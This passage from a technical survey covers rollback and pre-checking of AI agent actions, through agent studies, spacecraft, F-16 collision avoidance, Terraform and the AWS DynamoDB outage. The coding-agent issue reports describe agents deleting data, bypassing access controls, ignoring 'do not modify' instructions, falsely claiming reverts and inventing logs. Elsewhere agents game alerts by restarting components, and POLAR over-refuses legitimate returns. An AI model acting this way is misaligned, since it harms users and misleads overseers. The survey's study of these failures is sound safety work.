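Of the 203 tools that change something, Waghmare and Sufi rate 57 percent as irreversible and only 15 percent as restorable. They caution that these ratings are draft judgments prepared with the help of AI, and that the counts do not measure how the tools behave in use.

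### Disagreement over the labels

MCP lets developers label their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into the five classes, which let them compare the labels with their own ratings for 481 tools. The labels and ratings differed for 118 tools (24.5 percent), with the developers' labels stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated as irreversible had a read-only label. MCP has no label for compensation, so the labels and ratings necessarily differed for all 13 compensable tools in the comparison.

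Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, matching the draft on 75, rating 67 more strictly and 6 more leniently. Agreement was high at both ends of the scale (28 of 34 tools for R0 and 30 of 34 for R4), but Sufi agreed on only one of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable (R1). This matters because R1 changes are the only ones an agent may make without a person's approval or a budget.

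The match rate of 51 percent understates the draft's stability because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a fraction of the others. Weighting each class by its size gives about 74 percent. Neither figure measures accuracy. Sufi is a coauthor of the study and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after seeing an AI's suggestions. The ratings differed partly because the definitions leave some assumptions open, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change and who would carry out the recovery.

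Waghmare and Sufi also used recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-Bench to calculate how often an agent would have to ask for approval. Under their rules, 119 of 770 successful runs without an attack would have finished without asking for approval. A cruder rule that only separates reading from writing would have allowed 118. On these tasks, the five classes would have saved people almost no interruptions, though they could still help someone decide whether to approve a request.

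### What broke exact restoration

To test whether recovery works as described, Waghmare and Sufi carried it out on files, databases and Git, a system programmers use to record successive versions of their work.

In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and a program then tried to undo the edit. Restoring a saved copy worked if nobody else had changed the file since. If someone had edited another paragraph, restoring the copy erased that person's edit in all four test files. A *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If both edits affected the same line, the merge made no change, so a person would have to decide.

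A Git user records each set of changes as a *commit*, and usually undoes it by moving the branch back by one commit. In ordinary cases, this restored everything the researchers measured. During an unfinished merge, however, it also deleted the markers Git uses to detect that a merge is in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, moving back by one removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The draft's rating of the commit tool as restorable therefore needs conditions.

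The tests with SQLite, a small database program, show that a rollback can destroy someone else's work and still pass a before-and-after comparison. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table, including that row. The database then matched its original state exactly. A good test therefore has to check separately that later work has survived.

Changes to existing rows were easier to undo safely. The update tool committed its changes before returning, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. But if the program had saved the old value, it could write that value back on the condition that nobody had changed the row since. This conditional write restored the old value even when someone had edited another row, and it left the later value in place when someone had edited the same row.

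Whether an action is recoverable can also depend on software that the tool's label does not mention. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Any single recoverability class for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some cases.

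Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in practice. They also made the later edits before recovery started, so they did not test what happens when someone edits a file during recovery.

### Searching for an inverse before acting

A label doesn't include the steps for undoing a particular call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for those steps before the agent acts. A person first records which tools reverse or compensate for which others, under what conditions, and how much is lost. When the agent proposes a change, *POLAR* works backwards through the calls, looks up an undo step for each, and checks that step's conditions against the current database.

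Each undo step *u* gets a score *φ(u)* between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry. A compensation scores less, according to the share *ℓ* that is lost, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score of the whole undo sequence *π* is that of its weakest step:

*φ(compensation) = w · (1 − ℓ),  φ(π) = min φ(u) over all u in π*

In the tests, *POLAR* refused any call whose sequence scored below 0.80. At a confidence of 0.95, a cancellation that loses 10 percent scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20 percent scores 0.76 and fails.

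*POLAR* neither runs nor simulates the undo sequence, so the sequence is only a hypothesis about how recovery might work. Replaying a reverse plan in a model gives stronger evidence.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. The score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and its most frequently refused calls were returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Customers legitimately ask for these, so irreversibility is a poor reason to refuse an action outright.

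The search for an inverse may not explain the gains. In a further test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let *POLAR* use only exact inverses. The airline records contain none, so it refused nearly every change, and the model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. They conclude that they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. The weaker models probably gained because *POLAR* stopped them from making changes they should not have made, whether or not those changes were reversible.

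### Undoing logged actions in reverse order

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply sagas to agents that choose each step as they go. Nobody can write a recovery procedure for such an agent in advance, because its tool calls aren't known beforehand. RAC records every call in a log. When a tool fails, RAC first tries again if the problem looks temporary, then has a language model search for an alternative tool. If both fail, RAC works backwards through the log and runs a compensation for each completed call. It then updates the agent's context, the text that the language model works from, with an account of what happened.

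Developers can specify the compensation for each tool, such as canceling a flight after booking one. Otherwise, a language model looks for a suitable tool and works out its arguments. Most of the tests used RAC in this second way, so its rollback depended on the model's judgment even though the procedure around it is fixed.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions for recovery, and SagaLLM, which has a language model plan the whole task together with its compensations. They added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

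| Failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the flight bookings tested the undo mechanism. The temporary breakdown required a retry, and RAC handled the permanent one without running any compensations. In the booking task, the agent had to cancel the first two bookings after the third failed. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and the researchers recorded 15 compensations for the task, although only two were necessary. When they repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, none of the four methods succeeded in any run.

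On the customer-service tasks of *τ²-Bench*, RAC succeeded in 97 percent of airline cases and all retail cases, compared with 82 and 90 percent for the ordinary agent and 97 and 98 percent for SagaLLM. These figures include cases in which the agent handed the customer to a person without leaving unwanted changes behind. On the telecom tasks, RAC fully completed 99 percent and SagaLLM 2 percent. RAC used more tokens (the units in which language models process text), at 176,000 per task compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

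Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and token use on complex problems, but the comparison is shaky. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, so they repaired it themselves. Their tables also give different results for one planning task, with RAC succeeding in three of three runs in one table and one of three in another.

A more serious problem is that RAC assumes a tool without a known compensation has no side effects, so a rollback would ignore a sent email. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that raising an error for every missing compensation would block harmless operations such as printing text to the screen. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown call as irreversible. This causes more interruptions but avoids reporting a rollback as complete when an email has gone out.

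### Undoing repairs that make matters worse

RAC starts its rollback when a tool reports an error. During a cloud outage, a repair command can run without error and still make things worse, so an agent needs to judge the command's effect on the service. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for agents that repair cloud systems. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS groups repair actions into transactions of limited length, saves the state before each one, and keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. After each transaction, it uses a measure of the outage's severity to decide whether to keep or undo the changes.

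Its no-regression property, called *Transactional Non-Regression*, concerns this decision. Write *μ(s)* for the severity in state *s*, and suppose a transaction leads from *s* to *s′*. A rule that prevents regression is:

*keep s′ if μ(s′) ≤ μ(s), otherwise return to s*

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 requests are failing. The agent keeps a repair that reduces this to 25. If the next repair raises it to 90, the agent undoes that repair, which brings the number back to 25, and tries another. After any number of completed transactions, the service is no worse than at the start.

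That argument assumes that the undo works and that severity does not rise for other reasons during the repair. If traffic doubles, for example, the agent may undo a good change. The service can also get worse in the middle of a transaction, which is a reason to keep transactions short. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the property, so the property does not guarantee a repair.

The severity measure also has to reflect what users need. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 8 of 18 repair problems from an older benchmark, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting components, without fixing the defect. If the severity measure were based only on alerts, the agent would keep that false repair.

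Clark and colleagues compared STRATUS with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 90 simulated failures in a live cloud system. Each agent attempted every problem three times, both in a quiet system and with unrelated disturbances such as short network delays. Four of the researchers had also worked on STRATUS. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired the failure:

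| Agent and model | Quiet system | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's top score to its ability to undo a repair and try again. But STRATUS led Claude Code by only about 8 of 270 runs in the quiet system, and the two agents also differ in their tools and in how they process monitoring data. The cases STRATUS misdiagnosed are better evidence that retrying helps. In the quiet system, it still repaired 61.5 percent of them, averaging 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right.

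With disturbances, STRATUS lost its lead and fell 15 points behind Claude Code. This may be because a passing disturbance distorts the severity measure just as the agent decides whether to keep a repair, but the experiment did not test this. Clark and colleagues observed that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which could be one of the disturbances. With Kimi K2.5, the same undo mechanism repaired only about 40 percent of failures, which shows how much the results depend on the language model.

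### Rewinding the agent together with its files

Rolling back an agent's files leaves its context still describing the abandoned attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the files and the context together. Before each decision by the language model, it saves the agent's context and the contents of its working folder. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier save-point and writes a note about what it has learned. *AgentRewind* then restores the context and the files and adds the note.

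The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first, and a run ended after five successive failures on the same one. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three runs:

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
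| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model vetting every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| *AgentRewind* | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and preserve six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library but then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there created new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost the finished repairs. With *AgentRewind*, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, so it kept both the repairs and the original damaged files.

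Restoring only part of the state can be worse than not rewinding at all. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of the tasks when it continued without rewinding, but only 43.9 percent when the researchers rewound its context and left the files as they were. The agent then worked from an outdated account of the files. Rewinding the files but not the context gave 65.9 percent. Rewinding both without the note gave 51.2 percent, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

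The size of the benefit depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built the checklists themselves, and many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, *AgentRewind* raised the completion rate only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The agents also had a reliable checker that alerted them to errors, which an agent in ordinary use may not have.

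### Repeating an action after a restore

*AgentRewind* restores only the working folder. It cannot undo a payment or an email, and the restored agent may have no record of having already sent one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *ACRFence*. In their example, an agent transfers $500 and crashes soon afterwards. The software restores the agent to a save-point before the transfer, so it sends the money again and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

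A bank can normally recognize a repeated request by its unique reference. But after a restore, a language model writes the request again and may invent a different reference, in which case the bank treats it as a second payment. In tests with simulated services, the agent repeated the completed action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The tests used one language model and one agent program, so the exact rate may not apply to others, but the contrast leaves little doubt that the restore caused the repetition.

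As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose recording external effects in a log that the restore does not change. When a restored agent makes a call, a language model compares it with the log, ignoring details that normally vary between calls, such as reference numbers and times. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result and the action does not run again. If the recipient or amount has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

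Zheng and colleagues have not yet implemented this remedy. The comparison could miss a duplicate payment or block a legitimate one, since an agent may have a good reason to pay the same person $500 twice. With a certified plan, a simpler solution is to take the reference from the certificate, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* does. A restored agent that resumes the same plan would then send the old reference. This does not help if the agent makes a new plan after the restore, unless the checker first compares that plan with the log.

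Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated calls or related side effects for all 12 agent frameworks they examined, and none of the frameworks ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Google warns in the documentation for its framework that rewinding a session does not undo external effects.

### How much research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback the rarest capability. Most of the research is about how agents store and retrieve information, and much less is about how they correct or recover it.

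This kind of count can show what researchers have paid attention to, but not how many deployed agents support rollback, because a paper about memory may not mention a rewind function in the software it uses. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of a defined area rather than a complete census. The repeated transfers also show that having a rollback function doesn't guarantee that it works.

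An agent may edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service in a single task, and each of these systems has its own way of undoing changes, or none. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers have studied coordinated rollback within databases, sagas and cloud applications, but not across a mixture of systems that a single agent has changed. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every tool records with its changes. To abandon a task, a coordinating program would restore a snapshot where a system keeps versions and run a compensating action where it does not.

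If several agents share a system, undoing one agent's work must also leave the other agents' work intact. The identifier would show which changes belong to which task, but not whether another agent has since relied on one of them. *Tracking State Footprints* also leaves open when a system should roll back a half-finished task and when it should let the agent repair it.

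## What deployed systems show

Engineers have run pre-checked actions on spacecraft, in fighter jets and in cloud accounts for years, mostly without language models. Their records rarely include a comparison with the same system running unchecked. He and colleagues could run *Soteria* without its monitor and count the extra violations, but nobody would risk a Mars rover by turning off its safety checks for comparison. Anyone counting the failures a deployed checker prevented therefore has to estimate what would have happened without it.

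### Command sequences on spacecraft

Most spacecraft carry out command sequences prepared on Earth. A sequence might switch on a heater at 10:00, turn a camera at 10:40 and take a picture at 10:45. Before transmitting a sequence, operators check it against *flight rules*, a specification that protects the vehicle. These rules might forbid pointing the camera within 20 degrees of the Sun or moving a motor before it has warmed up.

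Software can test such rules by going through the commands in order, but a rule about the battery requires a prediction. Suppose the charge must stay above 40 percent, the battery starts at 70 percent, and the model predicts that the sequence will use 25 points. The sequence passes with a margin of 5 points. On an unusually cold day the heaters use another 8 points, and the charge drops to 37 percent although the check was correct. Teams therefore add larger margins, which reduce working time on every ordinary day.

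Space engineers call the executor an *executive*. The simplest kind issues each command at its set time. PLEXIL, the NASA plan language used for the handwritten comparison procedures in the lunar rover tests, lets a plan react to events. A plan consists of nested nodes with conditions attached. For a node that drills into rock, the start condition might be that the arm is in position, and the end condition that the hole is 5 centimeters deep. The node can also have an invariant, such as a motor current below 3 amperes. If the current exceeds that limit during drilling, the node fails at once and the surrounding plan can retract the drill.

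PLEXIL's executive is deterministic, so engineers can replay a puzzling run on the ground from its sensor readings. They still have to anticipate the situations the plan will have to handle. NASA has used PLEXIL mostly in prototypes and field tests, so it has flown less than ordinary command sequences.

### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The experiment ran from May 17 to 21, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, NASA's report on the flight. Operators gave the program goals to achieve within a given period instead of individual commands. An onboard planner worked out the schedule, an executive carried it out, and a component called Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries.

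Two years earlier, NASA researchers had applied model checking to the executive's services for coordinating parallel tasks. Errors in such code are hard to find by testing because they may depend on the order in which the tasks take turns. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The researchers translated the code by hand into a simplified model in the input language of SPIN, a model checker, which then searched the possible orders in that model.

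The abstract of *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* reports five previously unknown errors in Remote Agent, one of which revealed a major design flaw. The system's programmers believed that nothing else would have found the errors.

The experiment began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a text from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recounts that Remote Agent controlled the probe for nearly a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the program had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The component that issued commands had stopped, but other parts were still running.

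The cause was a deadlock. A simplified version needs two tasks, A and B:

1. A checks whether B has sent a signal. B has not, so A prepares to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, B sends the signal. No task is waiting for it yet, so it has no effect.
3. A starts waiting for a signal that has already passed.
4. B later needs something from A and waits too, so neither can continue.

As with agents' tool calls, the weakness is the gap between a check and the action that relies on it. Making the check and the start of the wait a single step, as in a conditional write, closes this gap.

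The deadlock in flight came from a mistake that testing had missed. SPIN had already found an error of exactly the same form in the code it examined, but that code did not include the part of the system that caused the deadlock.

The journalist John McHale reports that the Remote Agent experiment had met 70 percent of its objectives when the team paused it. The team traced the problem to a timing error between two parts of the program and judged it safe to continue without a fix. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that Remote Agent then made a new plan and flew the probe for six more hours. This completed the test but was weak evidence about the error, which had taken about 20 hours to appear the first time.

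NASA researchers later tried to find the error quickly with model checking. They read the code, picked out a suspicious part, modeled it in Java and reproduced the deadlock with an automatic checker. They had an advantage over anyone searching before launch because they already knew the code could deadlock.

This case comes unusually close to a comparison of model checking and testing, because one program contained the same mistake in two places. Model checking found one instance before the flight, and testing missed the other. One pair is too few to estimate a rate, but it is evidence against the idea that ordinary testing would have caught such errors anyway. The plan correctly called for the engine to stop, but the executor failed to carry it out, so no certificate for the plan could have prevented the failure.

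### Perseverance's onboard planner

NASA's Perseverance rover now does much of its own scheduling. Its Onboard Planner entered primary operations on October 5, 2023, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) report in *In OBP We Trust*. According to JPL slides, development began in 2016 and the test campaign began in October 2021, so the team tested the planner for two years before relying on it.

The planner is meant to recover the time lost to margins in the schedule. On earlier missions, operators on Earth set each activity's start time and maximum duration. If they allowed 90 minutes for a drive that usually took 60, the rover would typically sit idle for half an hour before its next activity, using energy to stay awake.

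With the Onboard Planner, the team sends the rover a file of activities with their dependencies and limits, and the rover decides when to run them. The planner predicts energy use and data volume and schedules within those predictions, according to JPL (2022). It also decides when the rover sleeps and when to heat equipment, and it can abort an activity and clean up afterwards. It reschedules after events such as a wakeup, a failed activity, or an activity that ends earlier or later than expected (JPL, 2025), so the rover can start its next activity as soon as a 60-minute drive ends.

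As a result, people now approve a set of activities and the constraints on combining them, rather than a single timetable. Five activities without constraints can run in 120 different orders, not counting differences in start times. The team can no longer inspect the schedule that will run, so it has to trust the planner to respect the constraints in every possible schedule.

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, written before the planner went into operation, projected energy savings of up to 20 percent. It also projected that campaigns of driving and arm work could take 25 percent fewer days. Regular use on Mars is good evidence that onboard scheduling can work on a real mission. The savings are harder to measure because the terrain, season and scientific goals change along with the software.

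A separate test in December 2025 used AI on Earth, rather than aboard the rover, to plan a route. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how vision-language models, which process images and text, chose waypoints for drives on December 8 and 10. According to the space news outlet Payload, the model was Anthropic's Claude, and engineers made minor changes to its route using images it had not seen.

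The rover drove 456 meters over the two days. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes this as done without human control, which is true only of the driving itself, since people had reviewed the route. Two drives are too few to judge how reliable the model's routes are, but the corrections illustrate how a separate checker can help when it has information the planner lacks.

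### One maneuver for a fighter jet

Many F-16 fighter jets carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can perform only one maneuver. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*, five times the acceleration of gravity. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the software predicts the jet's path from its navigation data and flight performance and compares that path with a digital terrain model. If a collision is imminent, the system takes over at the last instant, though the pilot can override it.

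Pilots often fly low on purpose, so an early trigger would get in their way. A simplified calculation shows how late it can be. Suppose the jet dives at speed *v* and angle *γ*, and needs *t* seconds to roll level. It then pulls up along a circular arc. About 1 *g* of the pull offsets the jet's weight, which leaves 4 *g* to bend its path. The height it loses is roughly

*h = v·t·sin γ + (v² / 4g)·(1 − cos γ)*

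The jet loses about 640 meters of altitude while recovering from a 45-degree dive at 250 meters per second, if it takes one second to roll. In the Simplex architecture's terms, that height is the edge of the recovery region. If a heavy load limits the jet to a 4 *g* pull, it needs about 800 meters, and a trigger set at 640 meters would fire too late. The system therefore depends on correct performance data as much as on a correct map.

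In 103 test flights, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.18 percent with 95 percent confidence. But test pilots set up these situations deliberately, and a disoriented pilot may get into trouble in ways they did not try.

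The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. It repeated those figures as a minimum when it announced a contract to equip Israeli jets, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The official count may be lower because it is older.

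Counting an event as a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is more secure here than for most safety systems because the system engages so late. In January 2020, a pilot lost consciousness over Nevada, and the system engaged at about 2,600 feet, according to Popular Science. Little else could have saved the pilot at that height.

Triggering the system earlier would make the count of saves less reliable. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an F-16 without the system. The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before radio calls from another pilot woke him, and he landed safely. An automatic pull-up at 15,000 feet would have been counted as a save, even though the pilot recovered without one.

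AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Even a perfect count of saves could not test this claim, because it would leave out any such crashes that still happened in jets with the system installed. Crash rates per flight hour before and after installation would be better evidence, provided the pilots flew similar missions in both periods.

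The known limits of Auto GCAS come from the data and hardware it relies on. A wrong position or an obstacle missing from the terrain data can make a dangerous path look clear. The terrain model doesn't include other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot act if the jet's mission computer fails, because it needs that computer's data. Taiwan's older jets also have analog flight controls, which must be replaced with partly digital ones before the system can be installed. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

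### Saved plans in cloud infrastructure

Terraform, a widely used HashiCorp tool, changes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Its saved plans are probably the closest everyday equivalent of certify-then-execute. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes a procedure with two commands. The first command compares the configuration with the current resources and saves a list of changes to a file. People can then read the list, or a program can test it against company policy. The second command makes only the listed changes, using the same software versions that produced the plan.

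The list shows each resource before and after the change. Reviewers cannot check values that the cloud provider will assign later, such as a new server's address, which the list marks as "known after apply". The list also shows when a small edit has large effects. In HashiCorp's example, changing one input value makes Terraform delete a resource and create a new one. That resource only generates a random name, but the same kind of replacement could destroy a database, so reviewers should look at these entries first.

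Terraform applies a saved plan file immediately, without asking for approval, on the assumption that someone has already reviewed it. The file doesn't certify that the review took place, so a company that wants to enforce review has to do so elsewhere, for example by allowing only an automated pipeline to run the apply command.

Terraform checks whether a saved plan is out of date. It records the resources it manages in a *state file* and gives each new version a higher serial number. As the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, a saved plan contains the serial number of the state it was based on and an identifier for that series of states. Terraform rejects the plan if either differs from the latest state when someone applies it.

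Terraform checks whether a saved plan is current by comparing two of its own records, without looking at the cloud. In HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, the reader saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket with a different tool. The state file's serial number stays the same, so the plan still counts as current. Terraform tries to upload the file and fails because the bucket is gone. Terraform also locks the state file while it runs, but the lock only keeps out other Terraform runs.

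That example ends harmlessly because the missing bucket causes an error. If a change instead made the planned action unsafe but still possible, there would be no error. For example, if a colleague put confidential files in the bucket after the plan was saved, a plan to make the bucket public could still go ahead.

The test can also reject a plan unnecessarily. Some commands change only Terraform's records, which makes a plan stale even though the cloud has not changed, according to an answer in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*.

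If a step fails, Terraform records the changes it has made, releases the lock and stops without rolling back. Suppose a plan creates a network, a database and two servers, and the second server fails because the account has reached its limit. The network, the database and one server remain, and the company pays for them. Someone then has to fix the cause and apply the configuration again, which is a form of forward recovery.

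A system's records can be wrong after a failure. HashiCorp describes a case in which Terraform deleted and recreated a resource, but the run failed before it stored the final state. The resource existed in the cloud but was missing from Terraform's records, so someone had to import it by hand.

HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends undoing a change by applying an earlier configuration. This can restore a setting exactly, but if a plan has deleted a database, the old configuration only creates a new, empty one, and the data has to come from a backup.

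HashiCorp's documents show how the mechanism works, but not how often a reviewer stops a harmful plan or how often a run fails halfway. Companies rarely publish such figures. Research on cloud systems has a similar gap. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026), a survey of work on reliability and scalability, found that 15.8 percent of the 1,003 studies whose type of evidence was clear used production data or production deployments. The rest used simulations, prototypes or test systems. The percentage is approximate because a language model did much of the sorting from abstracts.

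### Issue reports about coding agents

Public records of coding agents consist largely of complaints. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues, or user reports in a project's public tracker, from 13 repositories for coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures and kept 789, of which human reviewers confirmed 547. The study looked for harm during ordinary work, so an issue could count even if nobody was attacking the agent.

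Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. Agents carried out destructive operations, such as deleting code or data, in 134 failures and bypassed access controls in 100, though one failure can belong to several categories. More than 65 percent of the failures arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. None of the 185 research papers reviewed for comparison dealt with destructive operations, so the failure reports are valuable for showing a problem those papers had missed.

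In one report, a user wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code", but the agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system then failed to start. The agent claimed to have reverted the edit, but the change was still there. An executor that could only create new files would have prevented the edit, and an audit record based on the files themselves would have exposed the false claim. Al Hasan and Biswas count 86 failures in which an agent claimed work that it had not done, and 53 in which it also produced false evidence, such as an invented log.

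Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3 percent, but this is not the rate at which coding agents fail. The larger number counts reports, most of which concern other matters such as installation problems or requests for features. It does not include the sessions in which nothing went wrong, because users have no reason to report them. With *N* for the number of sessions, *p* for the chance that a session contains a safety failure, and *q* for the chance that such a failure ends up among the confirmed reports, the expected count is

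*confirmed reports = N · p · q*

The study's count of 547 reports is the product of the number of sessions, the failure rate and the share of failures counted, and the study doesn't measure these separately. If there were 10 million sessions and 1 percent of failures were counted, that would mean one failure in about 183 sessions. With a billion sessions and 10 percent counted, it would mean one in about 183,000. Both pairs of figures are hypothetical, and the reports don't show which is closer to the truth.

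The chance *q* also varies with the kind of failure. Users notice a deleted project at once, but one developer took six months to learn that an agent had set up an oversized database. The developer found out from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. People may also be more likely to report serious failures than minor ones, so the 60 percent rated high or critical applies to the reports, not to failures in general. The language models' vote may also have removed genuine cases, since people reviewed only the 789 issues that passed it.

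Comparisons between tools have the same problem. A tool with 300 reports from 10 million sessions has ten times as many reports as one with 30 from 100,000, but only a tenth as many per session. The companies that run the agents can count sessions. If they also had people examine a random sample, including sessions nobody complained about, they could estimate failure rates and compare agents that work under a checker with agents that don't.

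## What accident and outage investigations show

Investigators have access to the logs, the source code and the people who built the system, so they can often find out why a failure happened, which user complaints about coding agents seldom explain. Official reports on four well-known failures are detailed enough to identify the false assumption in each, and in all four cases some earlier check had passed.

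### AWS: a check that was out of date

Programs reach AWS's DynamoDB database through a name such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. Late on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB's DNS entry for AWS's Northern Virginia region became empty, and programs could no longer connect to the database there.

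AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a system with a planner and three executors, which AWS calls enactors. The planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DNS name and how much traffic each should get. The enactors run in separate locations and all apply the same plans to DNS, so that one can continue if the others fail. Before an enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

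Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave more details in a talk. According to the automatic transcript by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, each name has a lock, so that enactors take turns changing it. An enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. With plan numbers like those Howard made up for the talk, the failure went as follows:

1. Enactor A checks plan 110, finds that it is newer than the last one applied, and starts working through the names.
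2. A fails to get a lock several times in a row, which is unusual, and falls far behind.
3. The planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every name.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145.
5. A finally gets the lock for the main regional name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It relies on its check from step 1.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, although it is now the active plan. The name has no addresses left.

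AWS's engineers had expected enactors to install a slightly outdated plan now and then, since the next plan would correct it. Howard thought that even the empty entry would have been a brief problem if the enactors had been able to continue. A rollback feature stopped them. Whenever an enactor switched a name to a new plan, it also updated a rollback record in the same transaction to point to the previous plan, so that an operator could easily go back. With plan 110 deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The software couldn't handle this, so no enactor could install another plan.

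A lock only kept other enactors from changing the name at the same moment, so it did not close the gap between check and action. Each update already failed if another enactor had taken the lock. If the update had also required the active plan to be the one A had compared with plan 110, step 5 would have failed. The clean-up needed a similar condition, so that it deleted a plan only if no name was using it.

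People had to repair the entry, and other services took much longer to recover:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The DNS entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source of the outage |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures get key internal tools working again |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 2:40 a.m. | The last stored copies of the empty entry expire, and all customers can connect |
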